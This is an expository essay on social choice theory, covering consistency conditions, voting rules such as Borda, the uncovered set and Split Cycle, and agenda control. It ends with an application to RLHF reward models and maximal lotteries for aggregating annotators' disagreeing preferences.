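Kretz and Puppe find that γ causes most of the difficulty, whereas in Suzumura's result a consequence of α leads to the veto. Which condition causes the difficulty depends on how much information about people's preferences the rule may use. The majority rule with chains, for example, satisfies β, and therefore γ, without giving anybody a veto or dictatorial power, but it violates Kretz and Puppe's condition because it uses the votes between pairs to decide what is acceptable from a larger menu.

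Kretz and Puppe suggest a compromise in which the choice from a menu may depend on everything each person accepts from that menu, but not on what they accept from other menus. This allows approval voting, which selects the options that the most people accept and so always selects at least one. But approval voting can violate α. If the seven people each accept only their favourite, it gives the same results as plurality voting, and y wins from the full menu but loses to x when z is removed.

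## Choices that need not be consistent across menus

If a group accepts y from the menu of x, y and z but only x from the menu of x and y, no single preference can explain both choices. Gibbard saw nothing wrong with that. He traced Arrow's impossibility mainly to Arrow's combination of two requirements. The first is independence in Arrow's original form, under which people's preferences about options not on the menu do not count. The second, which Gibbard called fixity, requires one social preference to determine the choice from every menu. He held that Arrow's argument for independence removes any reason to want fixity.

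He argues that adding an option lets the group use more information about its members. When only x and y are available, independence requires the group to ignore what people think of z. When z joins the menu, their views of z start to count. Fixity would forbid the group to revise its choice between x and y in response. But such a revision need not be a contradiction, just as a doctor does not contradict herself by revising a diagnosis after a second blood test.

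### Does a longer menu tell the group anything useful?

The argument depends partly on why the group should ignore unavailable options. One practical reason is that a ballot lists only the candidates who are standing, and nobody knows how voters would rank the others. This reason fits Gibbard's argument well, but it no longer applies when the group has that information. If the seven people have already ranked x, y and z, and z then drops out, the group still knows how everybody ranked z.

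Another reason is that z is irrelevant in principle when nobody can have it. This also supports Gibbard, because z becomes relevant once somebody can have it. A defender of fixity would have to say that, on every menu, the comparison of x with y should depend only on how people rank those two. But Kretz and Puppe point out that when choices do not come from a social preference, it is unclear what "the comparison" would refer to. Defending fixity this way more or less assumes it.

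The other premise is that people's views of z bear on the choice between x and y. In the seven-person example they might, because the four people who prefer x to y all rank x immediately above y, while the three who prefer y to x rank z between the two. This could be a sign that the three care more, which would be a reason to choose y.

It is weak evidence, though, because the gap between two options in a ranking depends on what else is on the list. Suppose we add a fourth option w, which all seven people rank immediately below x. Now the four people who prefer x to y also have an option between the two. They do not care about x any more than before, and since everybody thinks w is worse than x, it is hard to see how w could help the group compare x and y. So a longer menu gives the group more information in Gibbard's sense, but some of that information is worthless.

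### Two ways to count Borda points

The Borda count has a local version, which lacks fixity, and a global version, which lacks independence. In the local version, the group recalculates the points for each menu, using only the options on it. In the global version, it calculates them once for the full list and uses the resulting ranking for every menu. For the seven people, y has 8 points on the full list, z has 7 and x has 6.

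| Menu | Local count chooses | Global count chooses |
|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | y | y |
| x and y | x, by 4 to 3 | y |
| y and z | y, by 5 to 2 | y |
| x and z | z, by 5 to 2 | z |

The local count satisfies Arrow's original independence condition because it uses only people's rankings of the options on the menu. It violates α, the contraction condition, because y wins when all three options are available but loses to x when z is absent. The global count satisfies α because its choices always follow one ordering. But it violates independence, because people's rankings of z can decide the choice between x and y even when z is not on the menu.

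Arrow himself mixed up the two failures. To show why independence is reasonable, he described three voters who give four candidates 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y drops out and the voters give 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie with 7 each. This violates β, the strong expansion condition, since x and z are both acceptable from the shorter menu but only x is from the longer one. As Kretz and Puppe note, it does not violate independence, because the menu has changed.

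### Why a group cannot keep both

Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, proved that the Borda count's dilemma is general. They put three conditions on a rule that chooses from every menu:

- If everyone finds one option at least as good as each of the others on the menu, and for each of the others somebody strictly prefers it, the group chooses only that option.
- The choice from a menu depends only on how people rank the options on it.
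- If any winners from the full list are on a shorter menu, the group chooses exactly those winners from it.

With at least three options, the only rules that meet all three conditions are serial dictatorships. Under such a rule, the group keeps the first person's favourites on the menu, then the second person's favourites among those, and so on. A fixed ranking breaks any ties left at the end. The local Borda count violates only the third condition, and the global Borda count violates only the second.

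The seven-person example shows how the proof works. Suppose the group chooses only y from the full menu. By the third condition, it also chooses only y from the pair x and y, although four people prefer x. Now let the three people who rank y, z, x keep their ranking, while the other four put x first and rank y and z however they like. Nobody has changed their ranking of x against y, so the group still chooses only y from that pair.

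Man and Takayama show that when everyone's favourite is one of two options, the group must choose from those two, which here are x and y. If the group chose x from the full menu, the third condition would make x a winner from x and y as well, which it is not. So the group chooses only y from the full menu and, by the third condition again, only y from y and z. This holds however the four others rank y and z, so the three people can force y over z by themselves.

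As in Gibbard's proof, this power extends to every pair. To shrink the group that holds it, we divide the three people between the rankings y, z, x and z, x, y, and give everyone else the ranking x, y, z. All three prefer z to x, so x cannot win. If y wins, the people who rank it first have the same power, and likewise for z. Repeating the division leaves one person with this power.

Grether and Plott (1982), in *Nonbinary Social Choice*, generalised Arrow's theorem to groups that cannot choose from pairs or other small menus. Man and Takayama derive this result from their own. With ten options, the theorem applies even if the group chooses only from the full list and the lists of nine, provided its choices from those menus are as consistent as an ordering would make them. Smaller menus add little, because members' rankings can have the same effect. If all the members rank x and y above the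 other eight options, the group is in effect choosing between x and y, even with all ten on the ballot.

### The second-largest slice of cake

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. We therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether it is irrational to choose y from three options and x from two. His example is a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her choices violate α, but they make sense once we know that she wants as much cake as good manners allow.

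Brandt and Harrenstein, in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, reply that the example describes the options incompletely, because each option combines a slice for the guest with the slices she leaves for the others. "The medium slice, leaving the small one" and "the medium slice, leaving the small and the large ones" are different options, so she has not reversed any preference.

This reply explains the guest's behaviour, but it needs a limit. If an option's description always includes the rest of the menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and α can never fail. The obvious limit is to include only what the chooser cares about. The guest cares about what she leaves behind. A town's residents probably don't care whether a swimming pool was also on the ballot when the council chose the library, so redescribing the options is a weaker excuse for the council than for the guest.

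The council can use Sen's defence if it has a reason for changing its choice. Gibbard's argument could supply one if people's rankings of the swimming pool really did reveal how much they wanted the library. Plurality voting has no such reason in the example with seven people, where it picks y from the full menu because x and z split the first-place votes, which is not a reason to favour y. Sen's argument shows that violating α is not always a mistake, but it doesn't show that any particular voting rule is justified in violating it.

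In the same paper, Sen extended Arrow's theorem "without demanding any internal consistency of social choice". This suggests that giving up α or γ does not avoid the impossibility, though Kretz and Puppe object to his independence condition, which concerns a group's power over pairs. If a coalition is decisive for x over y, it can block y from every menu that contains x.

We can see how much this matters by asking how such a power would spread from one pair of options to another. Suppose a coalition can block y whenever x is available. Its members prefer x to y and y to z, and everyone else prefers y to z. From the full menu, the coalition blocks y, and the unanimous preference for y over z blocks z, which leaves x. To conclude that the coalition can also block z whenever x is available, we have to attribute the rejection of z to the coalition's preference for x over z. But z was rejected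 because y was available, and nothing so far blocks z when the menu contains only x and z.

Kretz and Puppe's objection applies to this last step. They think Sen's condition is far from Arrow's original one and assumes that the menu makes no difference, which people who give up consistency want to deny. They seem to be right about majorities. If the majority that prefers x to y could block y on every menu containing x, and the other two majorities had similar powers, the seven people could choose nothing from the full menu. Sen's condition is much harder to reject for unanimous preferences, because it is difficult to see why a group should ever accept an option when all its members prefer another available one.

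### The top cycle and the uncovered set

Some rules follow the majority on every pair and still choose something from every menu. One is the top cycle, which is based on chains of majority wins or ties. It chooses the smallest set whose members each defeat every option outside it, so if one option defeats all the others, the top cycle chooses only that one.

The top cycle satisfies both expansion conditions, β and γ, but violates α. It can also violate the Pareto principle on larger menus. For example, when the seven people add w immediately below x in their rankings, the top cycle includes w even though they all prefer x.

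The uncovered set, which Peter Fishburn and Nicholas Miller introduced around 1980, removes this defect. Suppose for simplicity that no votes are tied. Option a covers option b if a defeats b and every option that b defeats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. In the example, w defeats only y. Since x defeats both w and y, x covers w, and the group accepts x, y and z.

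An option that everyone ranks below another is always covered. If all seven people prefer x to w, then anyone who prefers w to a third option also prefers x to that option, so x beats every option that w beats.

Equivalently, an option is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other option on the menu in at most two majority wins. If x can do this on each of two menus, it can do it on the two combined, so the rule satisfies γ. The rule doesn't satisfy β. The group accepts all three options from the menu of y, z and w, which form a cycle. When x is added, the group still accepts y and z but rejects w.

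The uncovered set has an odder weakness too, because an option the group rejects can cause it to accept another. Suppose the majorities among x, y, z and w go the same way as before, but a few people now prefer w to x. Add a fifth option, v, which defeats x and loses to the other three. The group rejects v, because z covers it, but accepts w, which can now reach x by way of v. If the group then applies the same rule to its shortlist of x, y, z and w, it rejects w, which can no longer reach x.

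### Consistency for the chosen set as a whole

Brandt and Harrenstein suggest judging consistency by the whole set of accepted options instead of each option separately. Under their first condition, if a menu is shortened without removing any accepted option, the group must still accept exactly the same set. Under their second, if the group accepts the same set from two menus, it must accept that set from the two combined. They prove that a choice function meets the first condition exactly when its choices can be explained by a preference relation over sets of options.

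The first condition guarantees that dropping rejected options never changes the result. The uncovered set violates it when v drops out. The top cycle satisfies both conditions, as does the minimal covering set, which Bhaskar Dutta proposed in 1988. This rule chooses the smallest set such that no option in it covers another and any outside option added to it would be covered. In the example with v, this set is x, y and z.

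Every scoring rule, including plurality voting and the local Borda count, violates the first condition. In Brandt and Harrenstein's example, three people rank the options x > z > y, two rank them y > x > z, and one ranks them z > y > x. The scoring rules choose only x from the full menu. Removing z, which was not chosen, leaves x and y tied by 3 votes to 3, so both become acceptable.

| Rule | α | γ | β | Dropping rejected options changes nothing | Never accepts an option if everyone prefers another on the menu |
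|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Borda count | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Local Borda count | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Top cycle | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Minimal covering set | no | no | no | yes | yes |

None of the last four rules gives anyone a dictator's power or a veto, and all four satisfy Arrow's original independence condition. This is an improvement on the oligarchies and veto-holders that return when α is required, and a group that mostly faces one menu at a time may lose very little by giving up α.

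Requiring chosen sets to be consistent can leave a group undecided. Suppose the seven people decide pairs by majority and must satisfy Brandt and Harrenstein's first condition. If they accepted only y from the full menu, they would have to accept only y from x and y. If they accepted x and y, they would have to accept both from that pair. Neither is possible, because x beats y by majority. Every other selection that leaves something out fails for the same kind of reason, so they must accept all three. The group is then no closer to a decision than under Sen's Pareto extension rule, though this happens only when majorities form a cycle, whereas one dissenter is enough to produce a tie under Sen's rule.

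### Whoever sets the menu

More seriously, giving up α gives power to whoever controls the menu. *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the observation that people who control procedures can restrict the options or arrange their order, whatever voting method the group uses.

 

Restricting the options is the simpler of the two methods that *Voting Theory and Fair Division* describes. It is very effective under the local Borda count, where the chairman of the seven people can get any result by removing at most one option. If he leaves the menu alone, y wins. If he removes z, x wins, and if he removes y, z wins. Under a rule that satisfies α, removing losing options can never make a winner lose. With the global count, whose ranking is y, z, x, the chairman would have to remove y to get z, and both y and z to get x. People are more likely to notice the removal of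 the favourite than the removal of a losing option.

Adding an option can also change the result. With w on the menu, the local count gives x 13 points, z 12, y 11 and w 6, which reverses the original order of x, y and z. Supporters of x, which came last without w, can therefore make x win by nominating w, even though everyone ranks w below x.

The global count shifts this power to whoever draws up the official list for the overall ranking. Suppose the town can afford only x or y. If the list includes z, y wins, and if it doesn't, x wins, even though z is unavailable in either case. By Man and Takayama's theorem, a group that wants to rule out both forms of this power and respect unanimity has to accept a serial dictatorship.

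How much power the chairman gains from setting the menu depends on the rule. Suppose four people rank the options x, y, z and three rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to each of the others, but y wins under the local Borda count by 10 points to 8. If z is removed, x wins by 4 votes to 3. The chairman can therefore decide between x and y by including or excluding z, although z has only 3 points. Under the top cycle, the uncovered set or the minimal covering set, an option that defeats every other option is the only winner, so x wins with or without z. Such an option still defeats the rest when some of them are removed, so the chairman can't make it lose by removing others.

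When majorities form a cycle, however, no rule that decides pairs by majority can prevent this kind of steering. Whichever of x, y and z the seven people choose, another one defeats it, and the chairman can make that one win by removing the third. Groups that use such rules therefore have reason to care about who controls nominations and when they close. The result may also change from y to x if bad weather or a builder's bankruptcy removes z, but that is less troubling because nobody arranged it.

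Candidates can change the menu themselves by withdrawing. If y is going to win and candidate z prefers x to y, z can withdraw and let x win. *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* defines a voting procedure as candidate stable if no candidate would prefer to withdraw when all the other potential candidates enter. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that this property conflicts with other desirable ones, and Grether and Plott's theorem gives a simple proof for elections in which no candidate is also a voter. In Man and Takayama's version, a procedure is a serial dictatorship if it respects unanimity and independence and if one candidate's withdrawal never changes which of the remaining candidates win, except when the only winner withdraws. An election without a dictator will therefore sometimes let a losing candidate decide which of her rivals wins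 by staying in or dropping out.

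## Relaxing independence together with rationality

Under the Borda count, people who change their minds only about z can reverse the group's preference between x and y. A milder violation of independence would let views about z turn a strict preference into a tie, but never into the opposite preference. In 1987 the economist Nick Baigent studied weak independence, which allows only this milder violation. It requires that if everyone ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, society does not strictly prefer x to y in one and y to x in the other.

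With three options, seven people who are never indifferent can meet this condition and have a social ordering without a veto-holder. They follow the majority on every pair unless the majorities form a cycle, in which case they declare all three options tied. Every strict social preference agrees with the majority, so it cannot reverse while individual preferences over that pair stay the same. The rule also satisfies weak Pareto, because if everyone prefers x to y and most people prefer y to z, then most people prefer x to z, so a unanimous preference cannot be part of a cycle.

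This stops working with a fourth option. Suppose the seven people add w immediately below x in their original rankings. Majorities then prefer w to y, y to z, and z to x. An ordering that never contradicts a majority must rank w at least as high as y, y at least as high as z, and z at least as high as x. It therefore ranks w at least as high as x, even though all seven people prefer x to w.

Baigent's theorem shows that, with at least four options, a rule has a veto-holder if it works on every profile, always produces an ordering, and satisfies weak Pareto and weak independence. Baigent stated the result for three options, but Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly pointed out in 2000 that it needs four.

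Holliday and Pacuit add that such a rule has only one veto-holder, so it cannot treat people alike. The argument resembles the derivation of Arrow's theorem from Gibbard's, because two veto-holders who disagree about a third option can make the social preference intransitive.

Weakening only the ordering requirement while keeping independence brings back the vetoes in Blau and Deb's theorem, so Holliday and Pacuit weaken both conditions.

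### Discarding the weakest win in each cycle

Their rule, Split Cycle, takes account of how large each majority is. If x beats y by 4 votes to 3, the margin is 1. The group works out its defeats as follows:

1. Find every majority cycle.
2. In each cycle, mark the win with the smallest margin, or several wins if they share the smallest margin.
3. Discard all the marked wins together. The remaining wins count as defeats.

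The seven people's majority preferences form one cycle, in which x beats y by a margin of 1, y beats z by 3, and z beats x by 3. They discard x's win over y, so y defeats z, z defeats x, and only y is undefeated. They do not conclude that y defeats x, since a majority prefers x to y.

The five-vote rule gives the same result here, but it ignores a 4 to 3 vote even when there is no cycle. Suppose four people rank the options x, y, z and three rank them y, z, x. Split Cycle chooses only x, while the five-vote rule chooses both x and y. An option that beats every other one is never part of a cycle, so Split Cycle counts all its wins and makes it the only winner.

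The defeats are acyclic, however many options there are. Every defeat is a majority win, so if some defeats formed a cycle, the group would have discarded the weakest of them. At least one option is therefore always undefeated.

Nobody has a veto under Split Cycle, because if six of the seven people share a ranking, there is no cycle and the group adopts that ranking, whatever the seventh wants. The rule also satisfies weak Pareto. A cycle cannot consist entirely of unanimous wins, so a unanimous win is never the smallest in its cycle.

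Steve Eppley and Jobst Heitzig had described closely related methods on an election-methods mailing list in 2000 and 2004. Holliday and Pacuit learned of them only after writing about the rule.

### When a group may withdraw a defeat

Split Cycle violates independence, since x defeats y when z is at the bottom of everyone's ranking but not in the seven people's original profile. Holliday and Pacuit think that a reasonable rule has to do something like this. We can see why with three people:

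| Person | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| Ben | y, x, z | y, z, x |
| Cal | x, y, z | z, x, y |

In the first profile, x beats y by 2 votes to 1 and everyone ranks z last, so it seems clear that x should defeat y. In the second profile, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, all by 2 to 1. Nothing distinguishes one of these wins from another, so a rule that treats all people alike and all options alike must count either all three as defeats or none of them. If some option has to be undefeated, x cannot defeat y, even though all three people rank x against y exactly as they did in the first profile.

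This example is persuasive because it needs few assumptions. Anyone who wants equal treatment and an undefeated option must either give up independence or refuse to let a 2 to 1 majority decide the first profile.

Holliday and Pacuit replace independence with a condition they call Coherent IIA. Suppose x defeats y, and the profile then changes without anyone changing their ranking of x against y. If the only effects are that some other options leave or some margins between other pairs shrink or disappear, x must still defeat y. With those rankings fixed, x can therefore stop defeating y only if a new option enters or a margin between another pair appears or grows.

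Coherent independence implies weak independence. If x defeats y in one profile, x must also defeat y when they are the only two options. If y defeated x in another profile with the same rankings of the pair, y would also have to defeat x in that same two-option vote, which is a contradiction.

Combined with equal treatment and monotonicity, the condition also guarantees that an undefeated option stays undefeated when a new candidate enters, if the new candidate does not beat it by a majority. Instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, does not guarantee this. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, it elected Bob Kiss, although majorities preferred Andy Montroll to every other candidate, including Kiss. Without Kurt Wright in the race, Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Split Cycle would have elected Montroll whether or not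 Wright ran.

For the seven people, adding z still makes x lose, but z beats x by 5 votes to 2. Adding w, which everyone ranks immediately below x, makes x win under the local Borda count. Under Split Cycle, y remains the only winner, because the group discards both w's and x's wins over y.

In 2020, the economist Eric Maskin suggested a different way to relax independence. Under his condition, the comparison of x and y may also depend on which options each person ranks between them. He hoped this would prevent similar candidates from splitting the vote. But Holliday and Pacuit point out that the Borda count satisfies his condition and still has spoilers. One example is the losing option that let the chairman decide between x and y under the local count.

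### How many defeats a rule can have

Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that meets six conditions:

- The rule treats people alike and treats options alike.
- Some option is always undefeated.
- A defeat remains if every voter is replaced by two copies of herself.
- When there are only two options, extra support for the winner does not undo its defeat of the loser.
- Adding two people with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.
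- The rule satisfies coherent independence.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that if x defeats y under any rule that meets these conditions, x also defeats y under Split Cycle. Suppose some rule met them all but had x defeat y where Split Cycle does not. The conditions imply that only a majority win can be a defeat, so x's win over y must be a smallest win in some cycle. If we remove every option outside the cycle and shrink the cycle's other margins to equal the margin of x over y, x still defeats y by coherent independence. But the wins in the cycle are now all the same size, so each option defeats the next and none is undefeated, which contradicts the second condition. The conditions about copied and opposite voters make it possible to build a profile with the required margins and number of voters.

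This sets an upper limit on defeats but no lower one, so a rule under which nothing ever defeats anything meets all six conditions. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) adds two conditions to rule this out. Coherent Defeat requires that a majority win outside every cycle count as a defeat. Positive Involvement in Defeat requires that if y does not defeat z, y still does not defeat z after one more person joins and ranks z above y. Split Cycle is the only rule that meets all eight conditions, and the paper extends this result to rankings with ties.

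The seven-person example shows how the two new conditions work. Suppose an eighth person joins and ranks the options z, y, x. Now x and y are tied 4 to 4, so there is no cycle, and y still beats z by 5 to 3. Coherent Defeat therefore implies that y defeats z. Since the newcomer ranks z above y, Positive Involvement in Defeat implies that her vote cannot have created this defeat, so y must have defeated z before she joined. If she ranks the options y, x, z instead, the same argument shows that z must have defeated x.

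### Advantages and standards

Holliday and Kelley place Split Cycle in a more general framework, the advantage-standard model. The advantage of x over y depends only on how people rank those two, and y's advantage over x is the negative of x's advantage over y. The standard for x against y depends on the rest of the profile and is never negative. Society prefers x to y exactly when x's advantage exceeds the standard.

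For Split Cycle, the advantage is the margin. To find the standard for x to defeat y, we look at every chain of majority wins that leads from y back to x and note the smallest margin in each. The standard is the largest of these numbers, or zero if there is no such chain. For the seven people, the results are:

| Comparison | Advantage | Standard | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1 | 3 | no |
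| y over z | 3 | 1 | yes |
| z over x | 3 | 1 | yes |

If a rule satisfies Arrow's independence, it fits the model with a standard that is always zero. Every rule that fits the model satisfies weak independence, because if x's advantage exceeds its standard, y's advantage is negative and so cannot exceed any standard.

Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, also fits if we use only the majority wins it accepts. It goes through the wins from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. When wins are the same size, Holliday and Kelley keep only those it would accept however the ties were broken. For the seven people, it accepts y over z and z over x and skips x over y. Tideman also filled in the rest of the ranking, which here would put y above x. That version violates weak independence, because if everyone moved z to last place,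 x would be above y by 4 votes to 3.

A transitive rule can also fit this model. One such rule ranks x above y when x covers y, the relation that defines the uncovered set. Two options tie when they have the same wins and losses against all options, and other pairs are unranked. Holliday and Kelley show that this relation is fully transitive, including ties, and that nobody has a veto. The advantage is again the margin. The standard is zero if every other option that beats x also beats y, and otherwise it is too high for any margin to exceed.

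Since covering is transitive, choices based on it are also path independent, which is the property Arrow wanted an ordering to provide. The theorem of Blair and colleagues does not apply, because covering violates independence for pairs. However, covering leaves many pairs unranked. In the example with seven people, it ranks no pair at all, so if z drops out after the vote, a group that keeps using the original covering relation must accept both x and y, although a majority prefers x.

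Holliday and Kelley doubt that a group should always want path independence. In their example, which has the same margins as the seven people's cycle, the group first chooses y over z. If it then chooses between y and x, it should accept x, which a majority prefers to y. But z beats x by 5 votes to 2 and has at least as good a record overall, so z's supporters could fairly complain if the group accepted x but not z from the full menu.

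### Why a transitive rule needs unranked pairs

Covering withdraws a strict preference by leaving the pair unranked. Holliday and Kelley prove that a transitive rule cannot use ties in the same way without giving some people vetoes. Suppose there are at least four options and the rule satisfies weak Pareto. Suppose also that if society prefers x to y in one profile, it finds x at least as good as y in every profile where each person ranks x and y as they did in the first. Then there is a group whose members each have a veto, and whenever they all prefer x to y, society finds x at least as good as y.

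To see where the vetoes come from, call a group strong if society always finds x at least as good as y when all its members prefer x. One strong group is contained in all the others. Suppose Ann belongs to this smallest group and prefers x to y, but society prefers y to x. Now let Ann rank w between x and y, and let everyone else rank w above both, without changing how anyone ranks x against y. Society still finds y at least as good as x, and it prefers w to y by weak Pareto. By transitivity, it prefers w to x, although Ann prefers x to w. The group of everyone except Ann is therefore strong, which is impossible because Ann belongs to every strong group.

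If society could leave x and y unranked in the new profile, there would be no chain from w through y to x. So the theorem excludes transitive rules that have no veto-holders and turn every withdrawn preference into a tie, but it does not exclude covering.

### Can the standard justify any verdict?

The model excludes some rules even though its standard for defeat depends on the rest of the profile. Holliday and Kelley show that a rule fits the model exactly when it satisfies weak independence and a condition they call orderability. Orderability requires the relative strength of different votes on x and y to be consistent. If one vote is enough for x to defeat y and another is not, with the rest of the profile held fixed, then no change to the rest of the profile can make the second vote enough and the first not enough.

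The Borda count does not fit, because it can reverse a preference. Charles Dodgson's rule does not fit either. It ranks each option by the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring options in people's rankings needed for it to beat every other option. In an example with 43 people, two move z above x and two others move x above z. The same change makes z overtake x against one background and x overtake z against another.

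The model still allows many rules, including dictatorship and majority rule with its cycles, since both satisfy Arrow's independence. Fitting the model therefore does little to recommend a rule unless there is a good reason for choosing that particular standard.

Split Cycle does better here than the other two rules because one person's ranking can move its standard by at most one vote. If a new voter ranks x first, the margin of y over x falls by one and the standard for y to defeat x falls by at most one, so her support cannot turn x from a winner into a loser. Holliday and Kelley note that it can under both covering and Ranked Pairs. Coherent independence also prevents Split Cycle's standard from rising when other options leave or other margins shrink.

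### When several options are undefeated

Split Cycle can still leave a group undecided. In the four-option profile that defeated the five-vote rule, w beats x, x beats y, and z beats w, each by 5 votes to 2, while y beats z by 6 to 1. These four wins form a cycle, and Split Cycle discards the three smallest, which are tied. It also discards y's win over w and x's win over z, because each is the weakest in a cycle of three. Only y's win over z survives, which leaves w, x and y undefeated.

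Holliday and Pacuit reply that some ties are unavoidable. If three options form a cycle with equal margins, fairness requires a tie, just as it does when two candidates each get half the votes. They expect ties among many candidates to be rare when there are far more voters than candidates. That is plausible for a mayoral election, but it does not cover a committee of seven voting on four proposals.

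They also say that a tiebreaker need not count as a further defeat, even if it narrows the field by a fixed rule before drawing lots. This is convincing for a lottery but less so for a fixed rule, because the group could use Borda points to choose among the undefeated options, and views about losing options could then decide the winner again. If the chairman breaks the tie instead, he can pick y over x or x over w, although five of the seven people disagree either way.

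## Whether an AI system needs a social ranking or only a choice

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has a problem like the committee's. It has to produce one answer to each prompt, and people often disagree about which answer is best.

Developers usually train these models partly on people's judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the replies to fit a reward model, which gives every possible answer a score, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

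A reward model gives each answer to a prompt one number, so it ranks all the answers completely and transitively, ties included. If the annotators disagree, this ranking is a social ordering. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, though the disagreement may reflect real differences in values.

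### Reward models and the Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. For answers x and y with rewards r(x) and r(y), it predicts that a share 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))) of people prefer x to y. It predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, and that 73% of people prefer x when its reward is one point higher.

If developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any reward, the reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to another drawn at random. At the best fit, no small change to one answer's reward improves the predictions. For this formula, that means the answer's average predicted share equals its average actual share, which is its Borda score. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted averages, so they also have higher Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst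 Zermelo in 1929 and credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

For the seven people, the average shares are 4/7 for y, 1/2 for z and 3/7 for x. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.19 for y, 0 for z and −0.19 for x. These rewards predict that 41% of people prefer x to y, but 57% do.

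Further training can turn this small difference in rewards into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard method, the trained model gives an answer with probability proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly developers push towards high rewards. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the model gives y about 40% of the time, z 33% and x 27%. If β is 30, it gives y more than 99% of the time.

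The rewards also depend on which answers developers sample. Suppose they add w, a rewording of x that all seven people find slightly worse than x. As with the local Borda count, x now gets the highest reward instead of y. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others.

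Real reward models can also fail in ways that the Borda count cannot. A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. If length were the only feature and the reward were linear, the highest reward would always go to the longest or the shortest answer, even if everyone preferred one of medium length. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards fitted in the usual way can reverse a unanimous preference, which violates weak Pareto.

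Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often linear rewards reverse group preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Where majorities formed a cycle, the researchers dropped enough majority preferences to break it but kept every unanimous one. In samples of 500 elections, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.51% of the remaining preferences and 2.24% of the unanimous ones. Their method reduced these figures to 1.39% and 0.44%. Their method also produces a linear reward, so most of the errors came from how developers usually fit the reward, not from the ranking itself.

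### Choosing by lottery

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, developers fit a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another, rather than one that gives each answer a reward. They then train the language model as if it were playing a game in which two players each produce an answer and people judge which is better. The aim is to find a way of answering that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent.

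For a single prompt with finitely many answers, the solution to this game is a maximal lottery. A lottery gives each answer a probability. We compare two lotteries by drawing an answer from each and averaging the majority margin between the two answers. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or positive. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries as a voting rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the rule in 1984.

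It is enough to check a lottery against each single answer, because any other lottery is a mixture of those. For the seven people, x beats y by a margin of 1, y beats z by 3, and z beats x by 3. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of x, y and z. The conditions are:

- Against x: 3r − q ≥ 0
- Against y: p − 3r ≥ 0
- Against z: 3q − 3p ≥ 0

So q ≤ 3r ≤ p ≤ q, which means that p, q and 3r are equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives x and y 3/7 each and z 1/7. Adding w does not change this lottery, and w gets no probability because everybody prefers x to it. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery if they do slightly better or worse than the original against other answers.

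John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, even when preferences between lotteries form a cycle. For example, getting x for certain can beat getting y for certain, which beats getting z for certain, which beats getting x for certain. This does not contradict the result that only acyclic preferences leave an undefeated option on every finite menu, because the menu here always includes every mixture of the answers.

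The lottery is undefeated before the draw, but whichever option is drawn, a majority of the seven people would prefer some other option. So we can defend the result only by arguing that the draw was fair.

### What the comparisons have found

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and the 2,048 comparisons came from an invented population.

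In the first experiment, two fifths of the population ranked the colours red, green, blue and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Blue was most people's favourite, but red had the highest Borda score. The model trained with a reward nearly always answered red, and the one trained to approximate a maximal lottery nearly always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, the reward-trained model switched to blue and the lottery-trained model still answered blue. In a third experiment, with an evenly balanced majority cycle, the lottery-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model always gave the same colour, which was green in that run.

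These results confirm the theory only for one prompt, three one-word answers and imaginary voters. The test with green was also an easy test of the lottery, because a majority preferred blue to each of the other colours. The seven people have no option that a majority prefers to each of the others, and if z becomes unavailable, their maximal lottery changes from giving x and y equal chances to always choosing x.

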